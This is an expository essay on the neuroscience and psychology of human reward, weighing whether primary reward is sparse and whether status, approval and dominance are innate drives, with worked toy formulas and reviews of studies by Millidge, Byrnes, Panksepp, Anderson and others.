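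The other route runs through the cortical input to the dopamine regions. Millidge thinks this input is useful because innate detectors are crude. A detector might respond to a photograph of a snake, and the cortex, which can tell that it is a photograph, could cancel the response. (Byrnes suggested that a film would be a better example, since he suspects the innate detector responds mainly to slithering.) But a connection that can cancel a signal might also create one. In the shop, the cortex classes the return of the money as honest and sends a favourable signal to the dopamine regions. These pass it on to the basal ganglia and the prefrontal cortex, much as if it had come from an innate sensor. The cortex has thus influenced its own training, and the customer becomes a little more likely to have honest thoughts next time.

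Millidge calls such signals "pseudo-primary rewards". They start in the cortex, so they are not strictly primary, but they would act like primary rewards on the rest of the brain, contributing to r in the prediction error and not only to V(s′).

There must be limits to this, or people could make any dull task rewarding just by deciding that it was. Byrnes's view suggests one limit, which is that desires fade unless they track some lasting pattern in the innate reward function. On that view, the cortex could keep honesty rewarding for a while without some innate reward behind it, but not for decades.

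Experiments give the second route some support. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that people can make novel, abstract stimuli reinforcing just by adopting them as goals, although they learn less well from such outcomes. The proposed explanation is that working memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind, lets people attach value to a goal immediately. This is roughly what one would expect if the cortex can generate something like reward, but only while the person keeps the goal in mind. However, the participants were doing a task that someone had set, and doing well at such a task may itself be socially rewarding. The goals also lasted only for a session, so the result may not extend to values that last a lifetime.

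### A fed, warm and safe person

Suppose an engineer is about to present a design to her colleagues. She has had lunch, her office is heated, and she is unlikely to lose her job. If primary rewards came only from food, water and shelter, nothing in the meeting would reward or punish her directly. But she cares a great deal what her colleagues think of the design, so a nod pleases her and a smirk can upset her for the evening.

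Byrnes's position implies that the engineer receives primary rewards and punishments throughout the meeting. Someone who thinks reward is sparse has to explain her concern differently. The value of her colleagues' regard may be entirely learned, like the bell's, or she may be trying to live up to her culture's idea of a competent professional, by either of Millidge's routes. Watching her in the meeting would not rule out either explanation. But Millidge did not insist on them, and he conceded to Byrnes that rising status brings primary reward. If it does, the engineer's reward is not sparse.

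A toy reward function shows how much depends on this concession. Let f be a person's supply of food and s her social standing, both in arbitrary units, and let her reward be ln f + ln s. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of either adds less reward than the one before.

| Person | Gain from one more unit of food | Gain from one more unit of standing |
|---|---|---|
| Starving (f = 1, s = 2) | ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69 | ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 |
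| Well fed (f = 20, s = 2) | ln 21 − ln 20 = 0.05 | ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 |

The starving person gains most by looking for food. For the well-fed person, a unit of standing is worth about eight times as much as a unit of food. If ln s is removed from the formula, she gains almost nothing from anything she does, which is the slack that Millidge describes. She is equally well fed with or without that term, so we can't tell whether reward is sparse just from how easily rich societies meet bodily needs. We also need to know whether social rewards belong in the formula.

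Some researchers exclude them by definition. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* describes primary rewards as those that satisfy basic physiological needs, such as food and water. By that definition, the engineer gets little primary reward in the meeting, but an innate circuit may still be responding to the nod.

Millidge can keep much of his conclusion if he stops calling primary reward "sparse" but still calls it "uncoordinated". Different groups approve of different things, so an innate reward for approval could occur many times a day and still leave the engineer's goals to depend on her surroundings. Culture would then shape what she wants through primary reward rather than in its absence.

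Millidge thinks "should" guides people where primary rewards don't, but Byrnes also has a rival explanation, in which "should" gets its force from a primary reward, the drive for status. He borrowed an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which people enjoy the thought of studying Swahili but not the studying, so they intend to learn it and don't. Byrnes suggested that ordinary desires come from hundreds of sources, including hunger, sex and laziness, while desires about what to desire come disproportionately from the drive for status. This would explain why people's plans to improve themselves are simpler and more consistent than their behavior.

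The behaviour of ambitious people seems to support Byrnes here. Another commenter on Millidge's essay pointed to company founders and professional athletes, who pursue their goals very hard although they have plenty to eat. Millidge replied that he had never denied that people optimise for outcomes, and that his claim was about the mechanism by which they do it. His reply does not explain what drives so much effort if primary reward is scarce.

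Byrnes agrees that reward is opaque, which is a separate question from scarcity. He can therefore also hold, as he does in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, that all human desires, even for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. A desire can come from the reward function without being predictable from it, as with the wish to get out of debt.

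### The reward paradox

Millidge and Byrnes both assume that the brain has a reward function and argue about its contents. Juechems and Summerfield ask where an animal could get one. In machine learning, a researcher writes the reward function by hand, for example by deciding how much to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly and how much to penalise it for breaking traffic laws. Nobody does this for an animal. Juechems and Summerfield call this a reward paradox because reinforcement learning explains how rewards change behaviour but takes the rewards as given.

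Juechems and Summerfield accept the usual view that evolution determined the reward function for needs such as hunger and fatigue, which the hypothalamus signals to dopamine neurons, but they doubt that this view covers everything people value. A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. A theorist can treat hunger as part of the environment in which the brain acts, but a mood or a moral conviction is harder to treat that way. They therefore propose that approaching a learned set point is rewarding too.

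Vegetarianism is weaker evidence than it seems that convictions can change a person's reward function. A vegetarian's innate reward for the taste of meat may be unchanged, while the thought of eating an animal has acquired a negative value that outweighs it. Her convictions would then affect her choices without changing her reward function.

The proposal is more persuasive about long-term plans. A school student who chose a career by its expected reward would have to imagine and compare an impossible number of futures. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that she first settles on becoming a lawyer and then does whatever brings that closer, such as studying for her exams instead of going out with friends. On this view, reward is progress towards a goal, so someone who has plenty to eat can still be rewarded often. The nod would reward the engineer if it brought her closer to the professional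 standing she wants, even if she had learned to want it.

They also think that laboratory work makes reward look simpler than it is. A researcher who keeps an animal thirsty and rewards it with water makes a single need dominate. Human participants have other needs during an experiment, and a participant might neglect the task to check social media. They say the researcher would most likely exclude that person from the analysis.

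Juechems and Summerfield support their view with an experiment in which people managed a virtual zoo of lions and elephants. The zoo's earnings depended only on the size of the smaller population, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. Participants' choices depended on what was on offer and which animal they were short of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked how much a choice evened up the two populations, regardless of the total number of animals. But the rules paid people to keep the numbers even, and both animals converted into money. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep track of a balance, but it doesn't show that they find balance rewarding in itself.

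*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated goals from rewards more cleanly. Earlier experiments had asked people to choose the best option, so the most rewarding option was always also the one that met the goal. This study asked participants to choose the best option in some cases and the worst in others. Across three behavioural studies and one brain-scanning study, how well an option fit the goal accounted for choices and neural activity more than its reward value did, although there were also separate signals of expected reward. The brain apparently tracks both how good something is and how well it serves the current goal. This supports the importance Juechems and Summerfield give to goals, but a signal that guides a choice is not necessarily a reward signal.

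If reward is progress towards a goal, it is circular to say that people choose their goals for the reward. The set points for hunger and thirst are presumably innate. Juechems and Summerfield consider whether a goal such as climbing a mountain develops from simpler goals, which in turn come from simple needs, and they note that friends and advertisers also suggest many goals. They say they don't know how people arrive at their goals, but suspect the process is partly arbitrary. They also acknowledge that people do some things purely because they like them, such as lingering at a party after their social duties are over.

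### Fixed rewards, different goals

Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, suggests how innate rewards could influence which goals a person adopts without fixing them in advance. He divides values into three levels. Basic values are innately good or bad experiences, and he includes protection, social bonds and social esteem among them as well as food, drink and sex. Contextual values are actions that lead to basic values in a particular setting. Ultimate values are general aims, such as conquest or piety, that a person follows in every setting. Rigoli proposes that the brain selects the ultimate value that seems most likely to bring innate reward across the situations it expects.

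Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, who has to choose between conquest, philosophy and luxury. The first three rows below give the probabilities that Rigoli invented for getting innate reward in each place. The last two rows average them for two different lives.

| Setting | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 0.9 (charge the enemy) | 0.2 (flee) | 0.2 (flee) |
| Palace | 0.4 (rally the nobles) | 0.4 (talk to philosophers) | 0.6 (drink) |
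| Public square | 0.9 (parade) | 0.5 (talk to philosophers) | 0.3 (court women) |
| Equal time in each | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 80% palace, 10% each elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

Conquest is easily the best aim if Alexander divides his time equally, but luxury is slightly better if he expects to spend most of his life in the palace. His innate rewards are the same in both cases. Rigoli adds that once Alexander has settled on conquest, he pursues it as an end in itself, even in the palace, where drinking would bring more reward. Following a single rule sometimes brings less reward, but it saves the brain from working out each case separately.

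In Rigoli's theory, reward is plentiful and goals are still open, so open goals do not require sparse reward. The theory is not evidence that esteem is innately rewarding, because Rigoli assumes that from the start.

The goals are open only within limits. Rigoli expects people in similar conditions to develop similar ultimate values. Byrnes sets a tighter limit in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, where he argues that adults gradually settle into the ways of thinking and acting that best suit their own innate reward functions. As people move house, change jobs and fall in love, they try out many ways of living and keep the ones that appeal to them. Since their reward functions differ partly for genetic reasons, this would help explain why adult personality is heritable and why the effects of parenting fade.

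Byrnes illustrates the point with a child who finds defiant thoughts innately rewarding. The child may have such a thought 3,000 times a day, and each time the reward reinforces exactly that thought. Parents can offer praise perhaps a few times a day. They cannot see what the child is thinking, so they may praise a child who has merely avoided getting caught, and the child may not enjoy the praise. If he is right, a culture cannot instill whatever goals it likes where innate rewards leave goals unspecified, because people will drop those that suit them badly.

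One of his examples also supports the other side. He cites the change in American opinion on gay marriage as evidence that adults are not stuck with what they learned in childhood. But American genes hardly changed in that time, so much the same innate reward functions must be compatible with opposite opinions. Heritability doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures differences between people who, in most studies, share a culture, and is little evidence of how far that culture shapes what they have in common. One reader also objected that a person might need more than a lifetime to reach the ways of living that would suit them best.

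### Which claims can be true together

Human reward is probably opaque, open in content and dependent on state all at once. Byrnes accepts all three, though he accepts openness only within the limits that innate rewards set. Juechems and Summerfield's proposal requires reward to depend on a person's state and goals, and those goals to be partly open, but it doesn't require reward to be rare. Rigoli's requires only that reward be open in content.

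Millidge alone argues from sparseness, and it is the only one of the four properties that Byrnes rejects. Sparse reward would make people's goals more open, because fewer rewards would constrain them. But Millidge's main conclusion, that people take most of their values from their culture, requires people's goals to be open but doesn't require reward to be sparse. The claim that reward is sparse is also the easiest of the four to refute. A single innate reward for approval would refute it, if that reward operated as often as people meet, talk or wonder what others think of them.

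## How many innate rewards humans have

There is no agreed list of innate rewards that would show whether approval is one of them. Psychologists and neuroscientists have published many lists of basic drives, ranging from a handful of entries to dozens, and status appears on only some of these lists.

### Lists from electrodes, questionnaires and evolution

Researchers can find innate circuits by stimulating an animal's brain with electric current and watching what the animal does. Panksepp reported that this method had revealed at least seven emotional systems in mammals in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011). He named them SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. He used capitals because he did not claim that the systems match the everyday meanings of these words.

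Animals learn to switch some of these currents on and others off even though they get no food or water for it, which suggests that the brain activity itself is rewarding or punishing. Rats make short, very high-pitched chirps when they are enjoying themselves, and they will stimulate themselves at every site where the current makes them chirp. Animals that lost their cortex early in life still have these systems and still play, so the systems evidently don't depend on concepts that the cortex has learned. But stimulation doesn't show which events normally activate a system, so it cannot by itself identify an innate detector.

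Panksepp recognized other innate rewards besides his seven emotional systems. He put hunger and thirst in a separate class, and sensory pleasures and displeasures, such as the taste of sugar, in another. Attachment is among the seven, since *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes PANIC as a system of separation distress that maintains social contact and bonds. Status and approval are missing from the list. Panksepp thought that feelings such as shame and guilt arise when primary emotions mix with thought and social learning. However, his method would probably have missed an innate reward for approval even if one existed, because an animal that feels admired shows no obvious action like fleeing or chirping, and a rat may not know what other rats think of it.

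Researchers who work within Panksepp's framework have counted different numbers of systems. Toronchuk and Ellis (2013), in *Affective Neuronal Selection*, proposed nine, adding DISGUST and a POWER/dominance system for rank. They asked, among other things, whether a system has its own pattern of circuitry and chemistry, whether related species share it, and whether its failure leads to recognisable disorders. They cited research on rank in fish, reptiles and crayfish as a sign that the dominance system is ancient.

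Panksepp thought dominance was learned, and Davis and Montag (2026) agree in *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales*. They analysed questionnaires from 425 native and 338 fluent non-native speakers of English. People who scored higher on dominance also tended to score higher on anger, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.42, and slightly lower on care. Davis and Montag suggest that people learn to want dominance through anger, seeking and a lack of care. But two separate innate systems could produce the same correlations. The emotion scales, age and gender together also accounted for less than a quarter of the differences in dominance.

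Davis and Montag's evidence from animals is also ambiguous. Puppies start to compete for a bone at five weeks, and in most breeds many more puppies control it completely by 11 weeks, months before sexual maturity. Davis and Montag take this as a sign that dominance comes from learning rather than testosterone, but an innate drive could also appear this early.

The debate over whether disgust is an emotion or a sensory displeasure matters less here. Tolchinsky, Ellis and colleagues (2024) reopened it in *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* because they thought it had not been clearly settled. If disgust is a sensory displeasure, Panksepp's list of primary emotions stays at seven, but the number of innate punishments is the same either way.

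The psychologist Steven Reiss and his colleagues asked thousands of people to rate hundreds of life goals, then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that rise and fall together from person to person. Grabmeier's 1998 report for Ohio State University gave 15 desires, including social prestige, fear of rejection and social contact. The later version has 16, including status, acceptance and social contact. Reiss and Wiltz compare these desires to the chemical elements because they think more complex motives are compounds of them.

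Factor analysis can only find desires that differ between people. Suffocation is surely an innate punishment, but if everyone rated breathing equally highly, the analysis would not find a desire for air. The result also depends on which goals the researchers put in the questionnaire. More importantly, Reiss was looking for things that people want for their own sake, and a learned value can also feel like an end in itself. His list includes honour, the desire to live by a code of conduct, but an innate circuit is unlikely to contain the code. Reiss and Wiltz link status to attention, which helps a young animal in the nest get better fed. That could explain why status evolved as a reward, but it could equally explain how each animal learns to want attention.

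In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010), Douglas Kenrick, Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues revised Abraham Maslow's pyramid on the basis of evolutionary function. Maslow's pyramid rises from bodily needs to self-actualization, the wish to fulfil one's potential. Their version has seven levels: immediate physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation, status and esteem, finding a mate, keeping a mate, and parenting. They removed self-actualization as a separate need because they thought much of it serves status. Their method identifies problems that human ancestors had to solve, but each problem need not have its own evolved reward. For example, keeping a mate may draw on affection, anger and fear of loss, which all serve other purposes too.

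Byrnes's "dozens" is only an informal estimate.

| List | Method | What it counts | Number | Status, approval or attachment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panksepp | Brain stimulation in mammals | Emotional systems, without bodily needs or sensory pleasures | At least 7 | Attachment |
| Toronchuk and Ellis | Neural and evolutionary criteria | Emotional systems | 9 | Attachment and dominance |
| Reiss and Wiltz | Questionnaires and factor analysis | Goals people want for their own sake | 16 | Status, acceptance and social contact |
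| Kenrick and colleagues | Evolutionary function | Problems that ancestors had to solve | 7 | Affiliation and status |
| Byrnes | Theory of how the brain steers learning | Innate circuits that cause reward or punishment | "Dozens" | Approval and other social drives |

Lists of basic motives based on questionnaires or evolutionary reasoning include status, but these methods provide the least evidence about innate circuits. Researchers who study the circuits directly disagree about whether even dominance belongs on the list.

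### Curiosity and empowerment

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argued in an online exchange with Byrnes that curiosity, empowerment and empathy explain most of what people do. He accepts that hunger, thirst, pain and sex are innate drives, but thinks they are satisfied too quickly to train a whole brain.

Curiosity, in this sense, is a reward for getting better at predicting. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its future states:

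E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here s is the agent's current state, A is its action, and S′ is the state that follows. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which measures in bits how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions.

Suppose an agent can enter either of two rooms, each with four doors. In the first room, each door leads to a different place. Anyone who saw where the agent ended up could tell which door it had taken, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In the second room, all four doors open onto the same yard. Nobody could tell from the agent's position afterwards which door it had taken, so its empowerment is 0. An agent that finds empowerment rewarding will prefer the first room, even if it needs nothing behind any of the doors.

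Varied outcomes raise empowerment only if the agent's choices affect them. If each door in the second room led at random to one of four places, the agent's future would be as varied as in the first room, but its empowerment would still be 0 because its choice would make no difference. Empowerment can also be higher when measured over more steps. If each place beyond the first room had four more doors, all leading to different places, the agent's empowerment over two steps would be 4 bits.

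Money lets a person bring about many different futures, and Cannell thinks this is why people learn its value so quickly. He explains the drive for status in a similar way.

Cannell's list of innate rewards is short, but its reward for empowerment would operate almost constantly. A comfortable person's options change all day, as when a meeting goes well or a train is late. This reward would also specify very little about a person's goals, since having more options helps with nearly any goal. The number of drives on a list is therefore a poor guide to how often people receive reward or how far it determines what they want.

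His main argument comes from machine learning. An agent that learns only from rare rewards hardly learns at all, because it seldom gets one. An agent that also finds new information or control rewarding can learn at nearly every step. This is a good reason to expect the brain to have a reward of this kind, but not to expect it to have few other innate rewards.

Cannell also mentioned the dopamine that the brain releases when someone wins a bet, which he attributed purely to empowerment. But money has a learned value, so an unexpected win would cause a positive prediction error even in a brain with no innate interest in control. Byrnes pointed out that almost any drive can lead people to want empowerment as a means of satisfying that drive. So the fact that people seek control doesn't by itself show that control is a primary reward.

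The evidence from games is mixed. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020), which Cannell cited, compared several possible intrinsic rewards using Atari games and Minecraft. According to Cannell, information gain matched human behaviour better than empowerment did, and a measure of how varied the player's observations were matched it slightly better still. He thought the researchers' way of approximating empowerment might explain its weaker match.

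Byrnes agrees that people are innately curious, but doubts that curiosity would lead them to the right things. A curious agent could spend its life studying the colours of pebbles, or a simple mathematical rule that generates endlessly complicated patterns. He thinks people also need an innate drive to attend to other people, perhaps through brainstem circuits that respond to faces and the sound of speech. Cannell replies that infants hear so much speech that any good learner would learn to model it, and that innate detectors merely speed this up. He adds that empowerment avoids the pebble problem because it rewards effects on the world.

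They also disagreed about revenge. Byrnes observed that people sometimes pursue it even when it destroys everything else they want. He thought revenge, guilt and pride looked like dispositions that would have helped members of small hunter-gatherer bands, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. Cannell accepted that anger is innate, but thought revenge is what an angry person plans. If Cannell is right, revenge can be a real motive without needing its own circuit.

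Byrnes also noted that psychopaths, autistic people and others differ greatly in the strength of their social drives, yet people in all of these groups can be clever and achieve difficult goals. This suggests that social drives are at least partly separate from the mechanisms of general learning. It counts against a theory that explains all human drives by empowerment, but Cannell's theory also includes innate empathy, which could vary independently.

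By the end, Byrnes and Cannell were closer than their numbers suggest. Byrnes still tended to doubt that one simple theory could cover all human social emotions, and mentioned a probable innate detector for eye contact and perhaps two kinds of disgust. But he was very open to the possibility that the two or three most important circuits explain the main features of social behaviour, while "the other 500 things" add subtle details. He suggested that he and Cannell might be answering different questions, since a full account of social instincts would have to include things like the slight effect of another person's smell on mood.

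### Why cell types are not a count of rewards

An anatomical argument seems to support a long list of innate rewards. Genes can wire a specific circuit only if its cells carry molecular labels that distinguish them from their neighbours. A region full of innate rules should therefore need many kinds of cell, while a region that learns could reuse a few kinds.

The human hypothalamus contains many types of cells. Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, measured gene activity in 433,369 cell nuclei from 11 donors and used a computer to group similar cells. The finest grouping has 452 types, 413 of them neurons. This is good evidence that the human genome builds an intricate hypothalamus, but for several reasons it doesn't show that humans have hundreds of innate rewards.

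The number of hypothalamic cell types depends on how finely the cells are divided. The same cells can form 4, 13, 52, 156 or 452 groups. In the ventromedial region of the hypothalamus, Tadross and colleagues found five types of neuron at the second-finest level and 23 at the finest. The increase comes from dividing the same neurons more finely, so it is not evidence that the region has 18 more functions.

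The number of cell groups found also depends on how many cells researchers collect. The mouse data included 5,244 AgRP neurons, a type involved in appetite, and they fell into five groups. The human data had only 373 in the main cluster, which did not divide further. Tadross and colleagues caution that this difference doesn't necessarily mean the mouse is more complex.

Several cell types can do one job together. Genes linked to body mass index were especially active in 291 of the 452 types. It is more plausible that many types contribute to the same few processes, or use the same genes for different purposes, than that nearly two thirds of them each have a separate function related to weight.

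Some innate functions also don't involve reward. *From identity to function* (Littleton, Tadross and Yeo, 2025), a review of hypothalamic feeding circuits, lists thirst, feeding, sleep, daily rhythms and puberty among the processes that the hypothalamus regulates. The hypothalamus can start puberty without using reward. The count could also be too low, because the atlas leaves out the brainstem, where Byrnes places many innate detectors.

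Researchers have to activate or silence a cell type to learn what it does, as Grove and colleagues did when they traced the hydration signal in mice. But mouse experiments may be an incomplete guide to humans. Tadross and colleagues found no mouse match for 131 of the 413 human neuron types, partly because the two datasets covered different areas. Even in an area that both covered well, 30 of 91 types had no match.

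Cannell could accept all 452 types, since his claim concerns which signals train most of the brain.

### What a count would have to fix

These lists differ widely in how they classify thirst. Kenrick and colleagues group it with hunger and other bodily needs in one level, Panksepp leaves it outside his seven systems, and the 1998 list from Reiss's research has an entry for food but none for drink. Thirst may involve two innate rewards, one for each of the two waves of dopamine activity that Grove and colleagues recorded in thirsty mice. If the taste of water is only a learned cue, there may be just one innate reward.

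One circuit can also underlie several motives that have different names. Anger may help explain why people defend their property, resent unfairness and want revenge. A circuit for separation distress could contribute to grief, loneliness and the fear of rejection. A psychologist who counts goals would then find more drives than a neuroscientist who counts circuits, without either being wrong.

Anyone counting innate rewards therefore has to choose a unit. For the dispute between Millidge and Byrnes, the most useful unit is an innate source of reward signals, meaning a circuit and its triggers. Two sources are separate if an experimenter or a mutation could disable one and leave the other working. Anyone counting also has to decide whether to include punishments, such as pain, and circuits that operate only in infancy or only in some people.

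It would need a rule for weak sources as well. Ecologists have a similar problem with rare species, and one of their solutions is to weight each species by its abundance. Applied to reward, the formula for this "effective number" is

N = 1 / Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of a person's innate reward and punishment, by strength, that comes from source i. Suppose that three circuits each provide 30 per cent of a person's social reward, and that 500 others, to borrow Byrnes's figure, divide the remaining 10 per cent equally. The effective number is about 3.7, although there are 503 circuits. One researcher could say that a few circuits explain most social behaviour and another that there are hundreds, and both could be right. The effective number also changes with circumstances. If food provided 95 per cent of a starving person's reward and punishment, N would be about 1.1, even if all the other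 circuits were intact.

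## Status, approval, belonging and dominance, and whether they derive from other motives

Lists of human drives variously include status, esteem and acceptance. A person can have one of these without the others, so a circuit that rewards one need not reward the rest. Approval may be as brief as a smile, whereas a person who belongs has a secure place among people who accept and value them. Status is rank, whether it comes from prestige or dominance.

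A boss whom nobody likes may get his way because his staff fear him. He has dominance, and therefore rank, but neither approval nor belonging. Dominance through fear is also different from power, which is control of things other people need. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, give the example of a supervisor who got his job through nepotism and whose subordinates don't respect him. He has power because he can dismiss people, even if he never intimidates them.

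A person can have approval and belonging but low rank. For example, her friends may want her at dinner more than anyone else, yet be least likely to take her advice.

Someone who gives money anonymously gains no status, approval, belonging or dominance from the gift, because the recipients may think well of the giver but don't know who she is. If giving still pleases her, the pleasure must have another source, perhaps sympathy, a principle, or imagining what people would think if they knew. Anderson and colleagues report that people in laboratory games contribute more to a common fund when others can see what they give, so recognition probably explains part of ordinary generosity.

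A forum user who posts under a pseudonym may work for years to earn a reputation among strangers. He wins approval and prestige but little belonging, since nobody will come looking for him if he stops posting.

### Prestige and dominance

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguish dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, from prestige, which rests on freely given deference. They trace prestige to learning. For example, if young hunters learn best by watching the best hunter at close range, they will offer him respect and favours in return for his company. Newcomers can then see whom everyone defers to and copy that person without judging hunting skill themselves.

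According to Melting Asphalt's *Social Status*, people also keep away from dominant people, whom they fear, and seek out prestigious people, whom they admire. Cheng, in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, connects the attraction to prestigious people with the benefits they provide, such as knowledge, which others can best obtain by spending time near them.

This theory explains why people give deference better than it explains why they enjoy receiving it. The best hunter gets gifts and help from his admirers, so he could learn to value their respect as he might any other sign that a gift is coming. Prestige could therefore have evolved without an innate reward for being admired.

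Rank is also scarcer than approval, because all the members of a group can like one another but they cannot all outrank one another. In an experiment with 226 participants, *Striving for superiority* found that people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. An innate reward for rank would need some way to compare people, whereas an innate reward for approval would only need to register one other person's reaction.

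### Gauges of acceptance and rank

The psychologist Mark Leary proposed that self-esteem is a "sociometer", an inner gauge of how far other people accept us, so a drop in self-esteem signals rejection. Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues (2016), in *Winners, losers, insiders, and outsiders*, introduced a rival, the "hierometer", which measures rank instead. They think people need it to navigate hierarchies, where they can win or lose contests.

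Sociometer theory predicts that a loved friend of low rank should have high self-esteem, because it holds that self-esteem measures acceptance, while hierometer theory predicts that hers should be low, because it holds that self-esteem measures rank. Mahadevan and colleagues found consistent support for the hierometer and mixed support for the sociometer. *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?* (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2019), a later survey of 940 people, suggests that people track both status and inclusion. Self-esteem rose with both, while narcissism rose only with status. But self-confident people may also find it easier to win respect and make friends, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

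A sociometer is a gauge and not itself a reward, but it could supply the current level of acceptance to something like the homeostatic formula. Any rise towards the set point would then be rewarding.

Rank does not seem to work this way, at least not with a fixed set point. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Blader and Chen told some participants in a negotiation that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These participants cared more than the others about being shown respect, whereas a thirsty animal cares less about water once it has drunk. In other studies, the stress hormone cortisol rose more in people of high standing when they had to perform in front of judges. People will also pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it. Perhaps the set point rises with a person's rank, so that a rank they once saw as a success becomes the minimum they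 will accept.

### The evidence that status is a fundamental motive

Anderson and colleagues reviewed research from psychology, sociology, economics and public health to find out whether the desire for status is fundamental. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals, which covers only prestige. They left out studies of dominance and remarked that few scholars, if any, have proposed a fundamental need to gain influence through fear. The review therefore offers no support for an innate drive to be feared, although Zeng, Cheng and Henrich see growing evidence that dominance matters in human groups (*Dominance in Humans*).

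Anderson and colleagues took four criteria for a fundamental motive from earlier theories of motivation. The motive must affect long-term well-being and health, not only passing moods. It must drive a wide range of behaviour and not derive from another motive. It must also appear in people who differ in culture, sex, age and personality.

They report that people with higher status among their friends, colleagues or neighbours tended to be happier. On average, someone one standard deviation higher in status was 0.45 of a standard deviation higher in well-being (the standardised coefficient). When business students moved from their class to a workplace, their well-being rose or fell with their status. Tay and Diener surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that feeling respected predicted people's positive and negative feelings better than meeting any other need in the survey.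 However, one of the questions about respect asked whether people felt proud of something, which is close to asking whether they felt good.

Health researchers mostly asked people to mark their standing in their community on a drawing of a ten-rung ladder. Those who placed themselves lower had more depression and anxiety and worse cardiovascular health. Sheldon Cohen exposed 106 people to a cold virus, quarantined them for five days, and found that those lower on the ladder were more likely to develop an infection. These associations remained when researchers controlled for income and education, or for habits such as smoking. But depression can also lead people to rate themselves low, which may explain some of the association. The findings on self-esteem are less settled than the review implies. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2021) call them inconsistent and inconclusive, and note that researchers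 have measured status in many different ways.

Several kinds of evidence support the second criterion. The vice presidents of one company all started with identical offices and one-pen desk sets. After one of them moved to a two-pen set, all of them worked their way up to three pens within four days. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title. Dickerson and Kemeny combined 208 studies of stress and found that cortisol responses were more than three times as large in tasks where other people might judge a participant badly as in tasks without such judgement. Schoolchildren who want to belong to the popular group report that they avoid asking questions when they don't understand the lesson.

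For the third criterion, Anderson and colleagues asked whether people want status only because it makes others accept them. In every study that measured both, status still predicted well-being, self-esteem or depression after the researchers controlled for acceptance. In the most direct test, a 2001 experiment, Leary, Cottrell and Phillips gave participants false reports of how many group members had chosen them as leader and how many wanted them in the group. Each report affected self-esteem separately, and the effect of being chosen as leader remained after controlling for how accepted participants felt.

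People also pursue the two goals differently. In another experiment, participants told to make a partner like them nodded, smiled, agreed and paid compliments. Those who wanted to seem competent avoided complimenting their partner.

Statistical control is weaker evidence here than it looks, because questionnaires measure belonging imperfectly. Suppose well-being depends only on belonging, with a coefficient of 0.5, and status has no effect but correlates with belonging at 0.6. If only 70 per cent of the variation in the questionnaire reflects real belonging, an analysis that controls for the questionnaire will still give status a coefficient of about 0.12. Leary and his colleagues assigned the reports at random, so their result depends less on the questionnaire.

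Anderson and colleagues admit that cross-cultural research is scarce, but the existing research suggests that both sexes, adolescents and adults, and people in very different societies all care about being respected.

### Why a fundamental motive may not be a primary reward

These criteria mostly concern a motive's effects on the people who have it, but whether a reward is primary depends on where its signal comes from. A motive can therefore qualify as fundamental without any innate circuit for it.

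Anderson and colleagues call a child's desire for ice cream a mere wish and a lower-level form of hunger, yet the ice cream's sweet taste probably causes primary reward. Money, by contrast, would meet three of the four criteria, even though no innate circuit detects banknotes. Poverty damages health, people do an enormous variety of things for money, and they want it wherever it is in use. It fails only the fourth criterion, because people want it for what it brings.

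The case for treating status as primary therefore rests on the third criterion, which Anderson and colleagues tested against only one other motive. As with Harlow's monkeys, ruling out one source leaves others. People might still want status because it brings safety, sex, help or a better job.

Anderson and colleagues themselves give an argument that the desire for status derives from other motives. They expect people to want status partly because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but they add a second reason for readers who distrust evolutionary explanations. In every group, high-status people get attention, privileges, influence and scarce resources, and these benefits alone are likely to create a strong desire for status. Such a desire would be a learned value, though it could still count as fundamental.

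### Skinner's generalised reinforcer

Skinner gave the oldest account of this kind. A conditioned reinforcer is an event with a learned value, like a bell that predicts a snack. Skinner thought some events come before so many different rewards that their appeal no longer depends on any one of them. He called these generalised reinforcers and counted approval among them. A parent who is pleased with a child is more likely to feed it, pick it up and play with it. Later in life, people who approve of someone are more likely to hire her, lend her money or invite her to dinner.

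A learned value of this kind could resemble an innate reward. Suppose approval leads one step later to food, help, comfort or protection, with equal probability, and each is worth 1. With γ at 0.9, approval is worth 0.9. After a large meal food is worth nothing, but approval is still worth about 0.68 because the other three rewards keep their value. The value of a bell that predicts only food would fall to 0. A person whose bodily needs are mostly satisfied could therefore still want approval strongly, even if all of its value was learned.

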